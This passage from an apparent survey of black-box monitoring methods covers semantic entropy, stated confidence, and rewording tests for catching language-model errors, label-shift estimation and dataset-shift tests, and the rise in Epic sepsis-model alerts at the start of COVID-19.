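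OOD inputs are also hard to define for these models. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, attributes the shortage of research on the subject mainly to the immense training corpora, which make it difficult to say what a model has not seen. *OODBench* (2026) raises a similar difficulty for models that handle both images and text, whose developers mostly keep the training data closed, so outsiders cannot check whether a category is new to the model. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model themselves, but observers of a commercial service cannot. For example, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos, so a story with typos is OOD for a model trained only on those stories.

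Misclassification detection is easier to apply to language models, because an answer is right or wrong regardless of what the training data contained. Researchers can use questions with known answers to test a score the way Hendrycks and Gimpel did for classifiers.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed measuring how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They use this to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. In their example, a model asked which protein variant the drug sotorasib targets sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

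The method has three steps.

1. Send the question ten times at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, so is the other. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

The second step puts two answers in the same group only if each entails the other. "Paris" entails "a city in France", but not the reverse, so these two answers go into different groups.

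If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is

SE = −Σ p_c · ln p_c

Suppose seven of the ten answers mean one thing, two mean another and one means a third. The entropy is then

−(0.7 · ln 0.7 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 + 0.1 · ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. It ranges from 0, when all ten answers agree, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when all ten differ, and a high value is the warning sign.

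The result depends on the sampling temperature. Near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so the entropy is close to 0 for every question. A threshold chosen at one temperature therefore doesn't carry over to another.

#### With and without token probabilities

The example above estimates each group's probability by counting answers. Farquhar and colleagues call this the discrete version, and it needs only text. Their standard version uses token probabilities, so *SENECA* (2026) lists it as a grey-box method and the discrete version as black-box. The standard version gives each sampled answer the geometric mean of its token probabilities, because multiplying them would penalize long answers. An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets 0.6 instead of 0.36. The method then adds up the answers' probabilities within each group and rescales the totals to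 sum to one.

The discrete version, which uses counting, seems to perform about as well as the standard one. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) compares the two on the five question sets from the original study, and their AUROCs differ by at most half a percentage point. On trivia questions, the standard version scored 78.7% and the discrete one 78.8%.

Ten answers are still a small sample, so a discrete entropy of 0 does not rule out variation in the model's answers. If a model gives its main answer 90% of the time, all ten samples will agree in about 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰), and the entropy will be 0.

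#### The results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 400 test questions from each of five collections, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, Google searches and elementary-school mathematics problems. The models answered in one sentence, without the source passages that accompany some of the questions. The researchers treated an additional answer, generated at a temperature of 0.1, as the model's real answer, and GPT-4 judged whether it matched the reference answer.

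The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and collection.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 79.0% |
| P(True) | 69.8% |
| Entropy over wordings | 69.1% |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal features | 68.7% |

P(True) is computed by showing the model its own answer beside some alternatives, asking whether the answer is true, and using the probability of "true" as the score. Grouping answers by meaning accounts for the ten-point gap between semantic entropy and entropy computed without grouping. The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 78% and 81% across model families and sizes.

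The grouping can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Only the full date entails the other answer, so the method put the two in different groups and reported a confabulation.

Longer texts need extra steps because a model may mention different facts each time it rewrites a paragraph. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were wrong. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The score was the average entropy over the six questions, using the discrete version because GPT-4 returned no probabilities at that time. This score had a higher AUROC than both baselines, but it needed 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for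 the whole set.

An observer can save queries by stopping once the answers agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) simulated such a rule on stored answers. The rule used about 20 samples per question instead of 50, with no increase in errors.

### The top option's probability

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because the answer is a single letter. If the service returns token probabilities, the letter's probability is the direct counterpart of a classifier's MSP.

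Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested whether a model's probabilities predict if its answers are correct, using 14 chat models and five collections of questions. The least accurate model, Falcon 7B, answered 29% of the questions correctly, and using its probabilities to detect errors gave an AUROC of 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The most accurate, GPT-4 Turbo, answered 87% correctly and had an AUROC of 86%. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83.

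The probabilities were mostly too high, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated than the others. Plaut and colleagues therefore expect the ranking of answers to improve as models improve, but not the calibration. A user can still work with uncalibrated scores. Plaut and colleagues chose a threshold from 20 labelled questions and let the models decline to answer when the score fell below it. This substantially improved the models' results under scoring rules that penalize wrong answers.

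This score probably works less well when a model reasons at length before answering. Once the model has written that the answer must be C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Some providers also withhold logprobs for reasoning models.

### Confidence stated in words

An observer can also ask the model to include a confidence between 0 and 100 with its answer. This takes only one query and works with any service. However, the model generates this number as text, and it need not match the probabilities from which the model samples its answer.

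*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that models tend to state the same few confidence values whether their answers are right or wrong, which gives a detector little basis for ranking the answers. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables. Average stated confidence was between 95% and 99% for every model except Gemini, which averaged 89%. Gemini was also the only model whose stated confidence was much better than guessing at detecting errors, with an AUROC of 81%. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 55% for stated confidence and 70% for the entropy of the model's token probabilities.

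Some newer models do better, but the results vary a lot with the task. The software figures below come from *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The mathematics figures come from *When Words Fall Short* (2026).

| Task | Model | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.6% |
| Software | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.4% |
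| Software | Qwen3.5 397B | 76.3% |
| Software | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.8% |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.6% |
| Mathematics | GPT-5 mini | 63.8% |
| Mathematics | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.4% |

The mathematics figures may be pessimistic because *When Words Fall Short* promotes a rival method, which left little reason to look for the best way to ask these models for their confidence. The models also differ between the two tasks, so the table doesn't show that mathematics is harder to monitor than software.

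*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models are most overconfident on the kinds of question where they are least accurate. Reading a model's stated confidence as a probability is therefore most misleading on the hardest questions.

#### Combining stated confidence with agreement

Asking a reasoning model the same question many times takes a lot of computation, because each answer requires a long chain of reasoning. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how much each extra answer improves the uncertainty estimate in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, using three open models of moderate size and 17 tasks. They measured agreement as the share of answers that matched the most common one, and averaged the model's stated confidence over those matching answers. They then averaged the two measures to get a combined score.

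| AUROC | Stated, 1 answer | Stated, 8 answers | Agreement, 8 answers | Combined, 2 answers | Combined, 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.3% | 81.4% | 79.4% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| Science and related subjects | 73.8% | 78.3% | 75.5% | 80.2% | 82.0% |
| Humanities and related subjects | 68.5% | 72.6% | 71.3% | 74.9% | 77.0% |

Combining agreement with stated confidence over two answers worked better than using either score alone over eight. With two answers, agreement can only be 50% or 100%, so it sorts the questions into two large groups. Stated confidence can then rank the questions within each group, which is probably why the combination helps so much.

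On average, stated confidence was slightly better than agreement, but with eight answers to each law question, for example, agreement had the higher AUROC, at 67% compared with 59%. The way a model is asked for its confidence also matters. In mathematics, six ways of obtaining a confidence score gave AUROCs from 68% to 74%, so an observer comparing scores over time should keep the request unchanged.

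### Rewording the question

An observer can also vary the question and see whether the answer stays the same. This is useful when a model always picks its most likely token, because repeating the same question would then give the same answer every time.

In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) tested four ways of rewording multiple-choice questions, from replacing words with synonyms to expanding the question with extra detail. They sent about ten rewordings of each question and used the share that produced the most common answer as the confidence score. With expanded versions of school science questions, this score detected errors by the small model Mistral 7B with an AUROC of 85%, compared with 74% for the model's own probabilities on the original questions.

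The comparison makes rewording look better than it is, because the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 60%. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question, so the method may have caused some of the errors it detected. The Brier score, which penalizes both wrong answers and misplaced confidence, was about the same for the two methods. An observer can avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the answer to the original question and using the rewordings only to estimate confidence, much as ODIN uses its altered image only for detection. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) later found that sampling answers to paraphrased questions improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

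#### Why agreement across rewordings can match a hidden probability

Yang and colleagues explain the method with a model that chooses between two answers, A and B. Let g be the gap between A's logit and B's. The softmax then gives A a probability of

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

Rewording the question shifts the gap g by a random amount ε, and the model answers A whenever g + ε is above zero. If ε follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1, the model answers A with exactly the probability above. The logistic distribution is a bell-shaped curve whose scale sets its width. With a gap of 1, the hidden probability is 73%, and 73% of the rewordings produce A, so an observer can recover the probability from the answers even though the service never returns it.

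This works only if the rewordings disturb the gap by the right amount. If the scale of ε is s, the share of rewordings that produce A is

1 / (1 + exp(−g/s))

Careful rewordings with a scale of 0.5 would raise the share from 73% to 88%, and loose ones with a scale of 2 would lower it to 62%. A gap of 2 with a scale of 2 gives 73% again, so an observer who sees only the share can't tell a more confident model with loose rewordings from a less confident one with careful rewordings.

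#### Why rewording does not give a derivative

This method is a rough counterpart of the derivative with respect to the input, since both depend on how the output changes when the input changes. But there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two wordings of a question, so a finite-difference estimate has no step size to divide by.

A change to the prompt can't shrink toward zero, as the step in a derivative does, because the smallest possible edit replaces a whole token, and replacing one word can change the meaning. When the service returns only text, the output also changes in jumps. The observer learns only how often the answer changed across a particular set of rewordings, and that frequency depends on who wrote them.

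Rewording a question can reveal uncertainty that repeated sampling misses. A model may give one answer all ten times it is asked a question, and a different answer all ten times it is asked a paraphrase. Semantic entropy would be 0 for each version, although at least one answer is wrong. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, warn that equivalent wordings can shift a model's confidence substantially, even with methods that have formal guarantees. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a measure of accuracy that gives credit for a question only if the model answers every paraphrase correctly.

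### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement can reveal an error only if the model's wrong answers vary. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer ten times, and the entropy is 0, just as it would be for ten identical correct answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes semantic entropy as a function of the model's answer distribution alone, so it doesn't depend on whether the answers are true. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address these consistent errors.

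Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, classed an error as repeated if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's most likely answer, and as varying otherwise. They then measured how well semantic entropy distinguished each kind of error from correct answers on science and trivia questions.

| AUROC of semantic entropy | Science, repeated errors | Science, varying errors | Trivia, repeated errors | Trivia, varying errors |
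|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.1% | 88.2% | 52.2% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 44.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54.3% | 87.6% | 44.3% | 90.7% |
| Mistral 12B | 36.3% | 82.1% | 44.9% | 90.9% |

This failure follows partly from the definition. If the entropy is 0 for every repeated error, no correct answer can have lower entropy, so the AUROC can't exceed 50%. The table confirms that the method can't detect these errors, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

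Tan and colleagues tested nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In larger models, varying errors were much rarer, while repeated errors were about as common or slightly more so. Semantic entropy would therefore catch a smaller share of larger models' mistakes. Other scores also did worse on repeated errors, though by less than semantic entropy did. The AUROC of P(True) was 53% to 75% on repeated errors, compared with 67% to 85% on varying errors.

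#### Repeated errors in larger commercial models

Ding measured how often consistent answers are wrong on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer-science course sent each of their assigned questions to OpenAI models 50 times. With GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the sampled answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. On the same questions, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often and was wrong in 36% of the cases where it did.

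Ding's result is compatible with the finding by Plaut and colleagues that the ranking improves with accuracy, because GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than the mini version on these questions (48% correct compared with 52%). Ding's result also shows that a larger model isn't necessarily easier to monitor.

GPT-4.1, which Ding calls a frontier model, dates from April 2025. Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller check of three newer Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where it reached 80% agreement. This check used only 48 questions with ten samples each, and Ding could not control the temperature. A few of the questions may also have incorrect answer keys.

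Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of the questions, and the mini version's on only 35%. Repeating a question with the options in a fixed order can't reveal this effect. An observer who uses multiple-choice questions should therefore shuffle the options between samples, which requires no extra queries.

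#### Checking with a second model

Errors that one model repeats may not occur in another. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore have exposed most of these errors, although the observer would still have to determine which model was wrong.

Ding found more overlap. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions that both got wrong, when chance would produce about five. This rate isn't comparable with the 9.6%, because it leaves out questions that only one model got wrong and because each question had only three wrong options. The overlap is still a reason not to treat agreement between providers as independent confirmation.

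Tan and colleagues instead gave the second model the question and the first model's answer, then trained a small classifier on the second model's internal features to predict whether the answer was wrong. On repeated errors by Qwen2.5 7B, a classifier that used Llama 3.1 70B's features had an AUROC of 87%, compared with 83% for one that used Qwen's own. An outside observer can use this method when the first model returns only text, because the features come from an open model that the observer can run. The observer also needs questions with known answers to train the classifier, and the classifier was less accurate when Tan and colleagues trained it on one subject and tested it on another.

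## Detecting changed inputs from a stream of predictions

Scores such as the MSP and semantic entropy are computed for one answer at a time. An observer who collects many predictions can also compare their distribution with an earlier one, which can reveal a change even when each prediction looks ordinary. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. For months it detects the disease in about 0.1% of patients, as in its training data, and then one week in January the rate rises to 5%.

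The model has not changed, so the X-rays must have. The true rate of pneumonia among the patients may differ from 5%, because the model makes mistakes. It may be higher, because the model was trained on data in which the disease was very rare, so it probably tends to predict "healthy" in doubtful cases.

### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues propose black-box shift estimation, which infers the true share of each class from a model's predictions. Epidemiologists published a forerunner of the estimator in 1966, in work on screening tests.

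Suppose a model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of well ones. If a share π of all patients are sick, the share it flags is

F = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π)

When 10% of patients are sick, the model flags 8% + 9% = 17% of them. Solving the equation for π gives

π = (F − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1)

If the flag rate rises to 31%, the estimated prevalence is 0.21/0.7, or 30%. To calculate this, the observer needs only the flag rate and the two error rates, without any new diagnoses or probabilities. Somebody must have measured the error rates earlier on patients with known diagnoses.

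With more classes there is one such equation for each possible prediction:

q(prediction i) = Σⱼ p(prediction i | class j) · q(class j)

Here p denotes probabilities in the old data and q those in the new. The observer knows every term except the class shares q(class j), and there are as many equations as unknowns. The table of values p(prediction i | class j) is a form of the confusion matrix.

The method requires three conditions. The most important, called label shift, is that only the proportions of the classes have changed, while each class still looks the same. This is most plausible when the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. An outbreak changes how many people have pneumonia, but perhaps not what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. Second, every class in the new data must also have occurred in the old data. Third, the confusion matrix must be invertible, which with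 two classes means that the model flags the sick and the well at different rates.

The method works even if the model is biased or badly calibrated, but a model that separates the sick from the well poorly gives imprecise estimates. In the example, dividing by 0.7 magnifies any error in the flag rate by a factor of about 1.4. With 500 patients, a flag rate of 31% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the prevalence could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 36%. A model that flagged 50% of the sick and 40% of the well would magnify the error tenfold. Waiting for more patients narrows the margin, but Lipton and colleagues point out that the estimate then describes a longer and partly outdated period.

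### Two explanations for the same flag rate

The rise to 31% could also have another cause, as with the moderation system that starts flagging more posts. If the prevalence is still 10% but the model now flags about 26% of well patients instead of 10%, the total also comes to 31%. This could happen if the model misclassifies images from a new scanner.

| | Before | Outbreak | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
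| Patients who are sick | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Sick patients flagged | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Well patients flagged | 10% | 10% | 26% |
| All patients flagged | 17% | 31% | 31% |
| Flags that are correct | 47% | 77% | 26% |

Black-box shift estimation gives a prevalence of 30% in both of the last two columns. In the outbreak, a flag is more likely to be correct than before, so a hospital should take it more seriously. With the faulty scanner, three in four flags are wrong. Counting more patients would not help distinguish the outbreak from the fault.

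As long as its error rates hold, this model will flag between 10% and 80% of patients, so a flag rate of 8% would imply a prevalence of −3%. A clearly negative estimate means that the error rates have changed, although sampling error can also push the estimate for a rare class slightly below zero.

An observer who only wants to know whether anything has changed can make weaker assumptions. If the model and the distribution of its inputs stay the same, so does the distribution of its predictions. A significant change in the predictions is therefore evidence that the inputs have changed in some way, provided that the model hasn't changed, which fixed probes can check. Lipton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits by removing some of the fives from one of two sets. When half of the fives were missing, a test on the classifier's outputs detected the difference better than a test on the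 images themselves, and nearly as well as one that used the true labels.

The reverse inference works only under label shift. Suppose the model in the example deteriorates until it flags 62% of sick patients and 12% of healthy ones. At a prevalence of 10%, it still flags 17% of all patients, although it now misses nearly twice as many of the sick ones.

### How well tests on outputs detect a shift

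*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the best-known comparison of methods for detecting changed inputs. The title refers to how machine-learning systems tend to fail silently, returning answers as usual when the inputs have changed.

They changed the MNIST digit and CIFAR-10 photograph test sets in ten ways. Three added noise at different strengths, and three combined rotation, displacement and zoom at different strengths. Another made adversarial changes, one removed some images of one class (the zeros, in the case of digits), and two altered both the images and the class shares. Most of the changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. The tests then compared between 10 and 10,000 of the new images with unaltered ones, at a significance level of 0.05.

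Images contain too many numbers for most two-sample tests to work well, so each method first reduces an image to a few numbers. One option is to use the outputs of an ordinary classifier. Rabanser and colleagues compared each of its ten probabilities separately, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test finds the largest difference between the shares of old and new scores that fall below the same value. If 60% of the old images had a "cat" probability below 0.1, and only 45% of the new ones do, the difference at 0.1 is 15 percentage points. To limit false alarms across the ten tests, each test uses a stricter significance level of 0.005. When only labels were available, they used a chi-squared test to compare how often each label occurred.

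The table gives the share of shifts detected, averaged over all the simulated shifts, for five of the methods.

| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's labels | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
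| Guesses by a classifier trained to separate old from new images | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier's probabilities did best overall, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues because most of the shifts violate the label-shift assumption. The first two rows also show the benefit of grey-box access, since the probabilities revealed 65% of the shifts with 500 images, more than the labels did with 10,000.

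The averages hide large differences between kinds of shift. These are the detection rates for the classifier's probabilities:

| Shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Medium noise | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Weak noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium rotation, displacement and zoom | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Adversarial changes | 43% | 83% | 90% |
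| Fewer images of one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Only one class, some images also rotated | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each rate seems to come from about 30 runs, so small differences mean little. The detection rate for weak noise is barely above the 5% false-alarm rate the test allows when nothing has changed. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) reran the benchmark and also found noise extremely hard to detect from the classifier's probabilities, while a test on the images themselves did fairly well. This is probably because the noise barely affects the classifier. If so, missing it does little harm, since the answers are about as good as before.

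The poor result for missing images is more surprising, because removing images of one class is a pure label shift, the case the theory was made for. The small size of the change probably explains much of this result. Removing a tenth of one class out of ten reduces its share from 10% to about 9.1%. In a sample of 1,000 images, a class's share varies by about one percentage point by chance, so even a test using the true labels would usually miss the change.

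Shifts that affect few inputs are hard to detect for a similar reason. With 1,000 images, the test on probabilities detected 84% of shifts when all the images were affected and 54% when a tenth were. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that detectors which judge one input at a time may work better when few inputs are affected.

All these tests compare two finished batches, but a monitor usually has to keep testing as predictions arrive. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, monitor the distribution of a classifier's top probability. In a simulation, they repeated a test on a growing sample after every new value, 81 times in all, and found that testing at the 0.05 level gave about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. They therefore use a test designed for accumulating data.

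#### Harmless shifts

A test can also correctly detect a shift that doesn't matter. Rabanser and colleagues tried their methods on photographs of a hundred objects, using half of each object's viewing angles as the old data and the other half as the new. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

They even found a shift between the training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers usually treat as coming from one distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the shift had a negligible effect on the classifier. With enough data, any real difference produces a tiny p-value, even if the difference is harmless.

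Judging how much a change in inputs harms accuracy requires labels, but perhaps not many. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to separate old images from new ones, picked the new images it most clearly distinguished from the old ones, and checked the original model's answers on those. They report that this approximated the model's accuracy with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample, or 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images. But the most distinctive images aren't typical, so if only a tenth of the inputs have changed, accuracy on those images will make the harm look worse than it is.

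### Combining outputs with inputs

The classifier's probabilities did well in *Failing Loudly* partly because of the shifts it tested. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with changes that hospitals face, using chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. It varied how common the disease was, the proportion of women among the patients, and which scanners or hospitals the images came from.

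Tests on the model's outputs were the best at detecting a change in how common the disease was, but they were poor at detecting almost all other changes. On chest X-rays, they detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the proportion of women, which is no better than the false alarm rate. With mammograms from 250 examinations, they detected about 25% of scanner changes. Tests on image features detected at least 80% of these scanner changes, unless the features came from a network with random weights.

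The best features came from networks trained without labels, which learn to describe an image in general, not just the aspects relevant to one diagnosis. A network trained this way on ordinary photographs worked about as well as one trained on medical images, so an observer can download a suitable network and doesn't need access to the monitored model's internals. The choice of network may explain why an earlier study of retinal images, cited by Roschewitz and colleagues, found tests on image features less accurate than tests on outputs.

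They then combined the two kinds of test to identify the type of shift. In the earlier example, where the flag rate rises from 17% to 31%, the procedure would go roughly as follows.

1. Test whether the outputs or the image features differ from those of a reference set, whose diagnoses are known.
2. If they do, estimate the new prevalence from the outputs, much as Lipton and colleagues do. Here the estimate is 30%.
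3. Resample the reference set so that 30% of its patients are sick.
4. Compare the image features again. If the difference has disappeared, the prevalence has changed and nothing else.
5. If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed. A further test on the outputs shows whether the prevalence has changed as well.

The resampled reference images should resemble the new ones if there is a real outbreak, but not if there is a new scanner. Lipton and colleagues had suggested in an appendix a similar check to test the label-shift assumption.

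Roschewitz and colleagues report that the procedure correctly identified changes in prevalence 85% of the time with 500 new images and 95% with 1,000. For changes of scanner or hospital, average accuracy was 89% with 500 images (or 250 examinations, for mammograms). When prevalence and images changed together, accuracy was 85% with 1,000 images. Telling these changes apart matters because a hospital can often correct for a change in prevalence by adjusting the model's outputs, but the same adjustment can make the errors worse if the cause is a new scanner.

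The procedure only works for someone who sees the inputs, such as a hospital. A regulator who receives only the daily number of flags can't use it. It also can't show what has changed in the images, or whether the change has made the diagnoses worse. An observer who monitors inputs will get some alarms about differences that have little effect on the model. In *Drift Detection for Black Box Deep Learning Models*, Piano, Garcea and colleagues (2024) monitored a program that splits invoices into parts such as header and table. A separate network readily detected new background pictures on the invoices, but earlier work had shown that these pictures hardly affected the program.

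### Sepsis alerts at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic

Hospitals faced the same ambiguity in the spring of 2020. Many American hospitals use a program called the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The program gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The university's hospital alerts nurses and doctors when the score reaches 6.

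In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported too many of them. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later examined whether the data supported the nurses' reports. They collected the scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, aligned the dates by each hospital's first COVID-19 case, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

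| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alerts as a share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35%, the number of alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert more than doubled. That share had stayed between 9% and 10% in the two months before the first case, so the change is far too large to be due to chance.

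#### What the rise in alerts proved

The counts confirm what the nurses said about their workload, but they don't show whether the program had become less accurate, which Wong and colleagues acknowledge they did not evaluate.

Part of the rise in the share came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, because the patients who stayed away were healthier than average. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). Cancellations can therefore explain less than half of the rise from 9% to 21%, and none of the 410 additional alerts per day. Those alerts must have come from patients who were sicker than the earlier ones, or whose data the program was more likely to classify as sepsis.

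Wong and colleagues cite a finding that more than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 during the first wave needed intensive care or died. The program's extra alerts were correct if many of these patients had sepsis, but were false alarms if the patients had fevers and fast heartbeats without it. The alert counts are consistent with either explanation or a mixture of the two.

Black-box shift estimation would have attributed the whole rise to sepsis, because it assumes that patients without sepsis look the same as before. But in February that group included many people recovering from planned operations, and in April it included many people with a new disease.

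Published accounts differ in how much they claim. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal, states as fact that the Michigan hospital had to deactivate the model because of "spurious alerting". It explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, but gives no accuracy figures. Four months later, Wong and colleagues wrote only that the increase "could have resulted from dataset shift". Karandeep Singh, who heads the hospital's committee on clinical AI, co-wrote both. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* goes further than either, saying that COVID-19 made the tool "ineffective".

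The alert counts support the more cautious version. The letter's explanation is plausible, and the committee may have had unpublished evidence from individual patients. Pausing the alerts was defensible even without such evidence, because overworked nurses can't respond to every alert, even if most are correct.

#### What labels had to add

To find out whether the extra alerts were false, someone would have had to define sepsis, then read the records of a sample of patients from before and after the change and decide which of them had it. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, describes a study of five Massachusetts hospitals in which 1.5% of hospital stays from March 2020 to November 2022 involved sepsis associated with COVID-19. An alert for one of these patients is correct unless "sepsis" means only bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals designed their response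 to the alerts for bacterial sepsis.

Labels can also reveal problems that a steady alert rate doesn't show. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the Epic model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays, of which 7% involved sepsis. According to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and the data came from 2018 and 2019, so the pandemic can't have caused the misses. An observer who watched only for changes in the number of alerts would have seen no reason for concern until March 2020.

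*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports the kind of accuracy figures that the alert counts lack, though for a different sepsis model. Of 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 62% of these and about 12% of the others, so there were six false alerts for every true one.

Repeating such a check later shows whether the error rates have changed. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 typical patients, 11 of whom have sepsis, the model would miss one more case than in the earlier period and raise seven more false alarms, so it would flag six more patients in total. Someone who saw only the flags and assumed that the error rates still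 held would conclude that sepsis had become more common, when in fact the model had become worse at both detecting sepsis and ruling it out.

A first check needs few records when the competing explanations imply very different results. In the invented example where the flag rate rises to 31%, 77% of the flags are correct if there is an outbreak and 26% if false alarms have increased. A doctor who reviewed 20 flagged patients would expect to find about 15 sick ones in an outbreak and about five otherwise. Missed cases take more records to measure because few of the patients whom the model did not flag are sick, about 9% in an outbreak and 3% otherwise. A sample of 20 would probably contain at most two sick patients in either case, so the doctor would need to read a few hundred records to measure the rate with any precision.

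## Rates of change over time: predicting a controller's failure

A hospital can take a few days to review patient records and work out why its alerts have changed. But when software steers a car, the observer needs a warning before it fails, so the monitor has to forecast what the software will do next.

*Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts a controller's failure from derivatives with respect to time, whereas ODIN uses derivatives with respect to the input. A controller is software that repeatedly reads a machine's state and issues commands such as steering angles, and the monitor works on any machine run by one. At regular intervals, the monitor receives the machine's state, such as its position and speed. Using the monitor doesn't require knowing how the controller works or what physical laws govern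 the machine, but it does require measuring how the machine moves, which the controller's outputs alone don't show.

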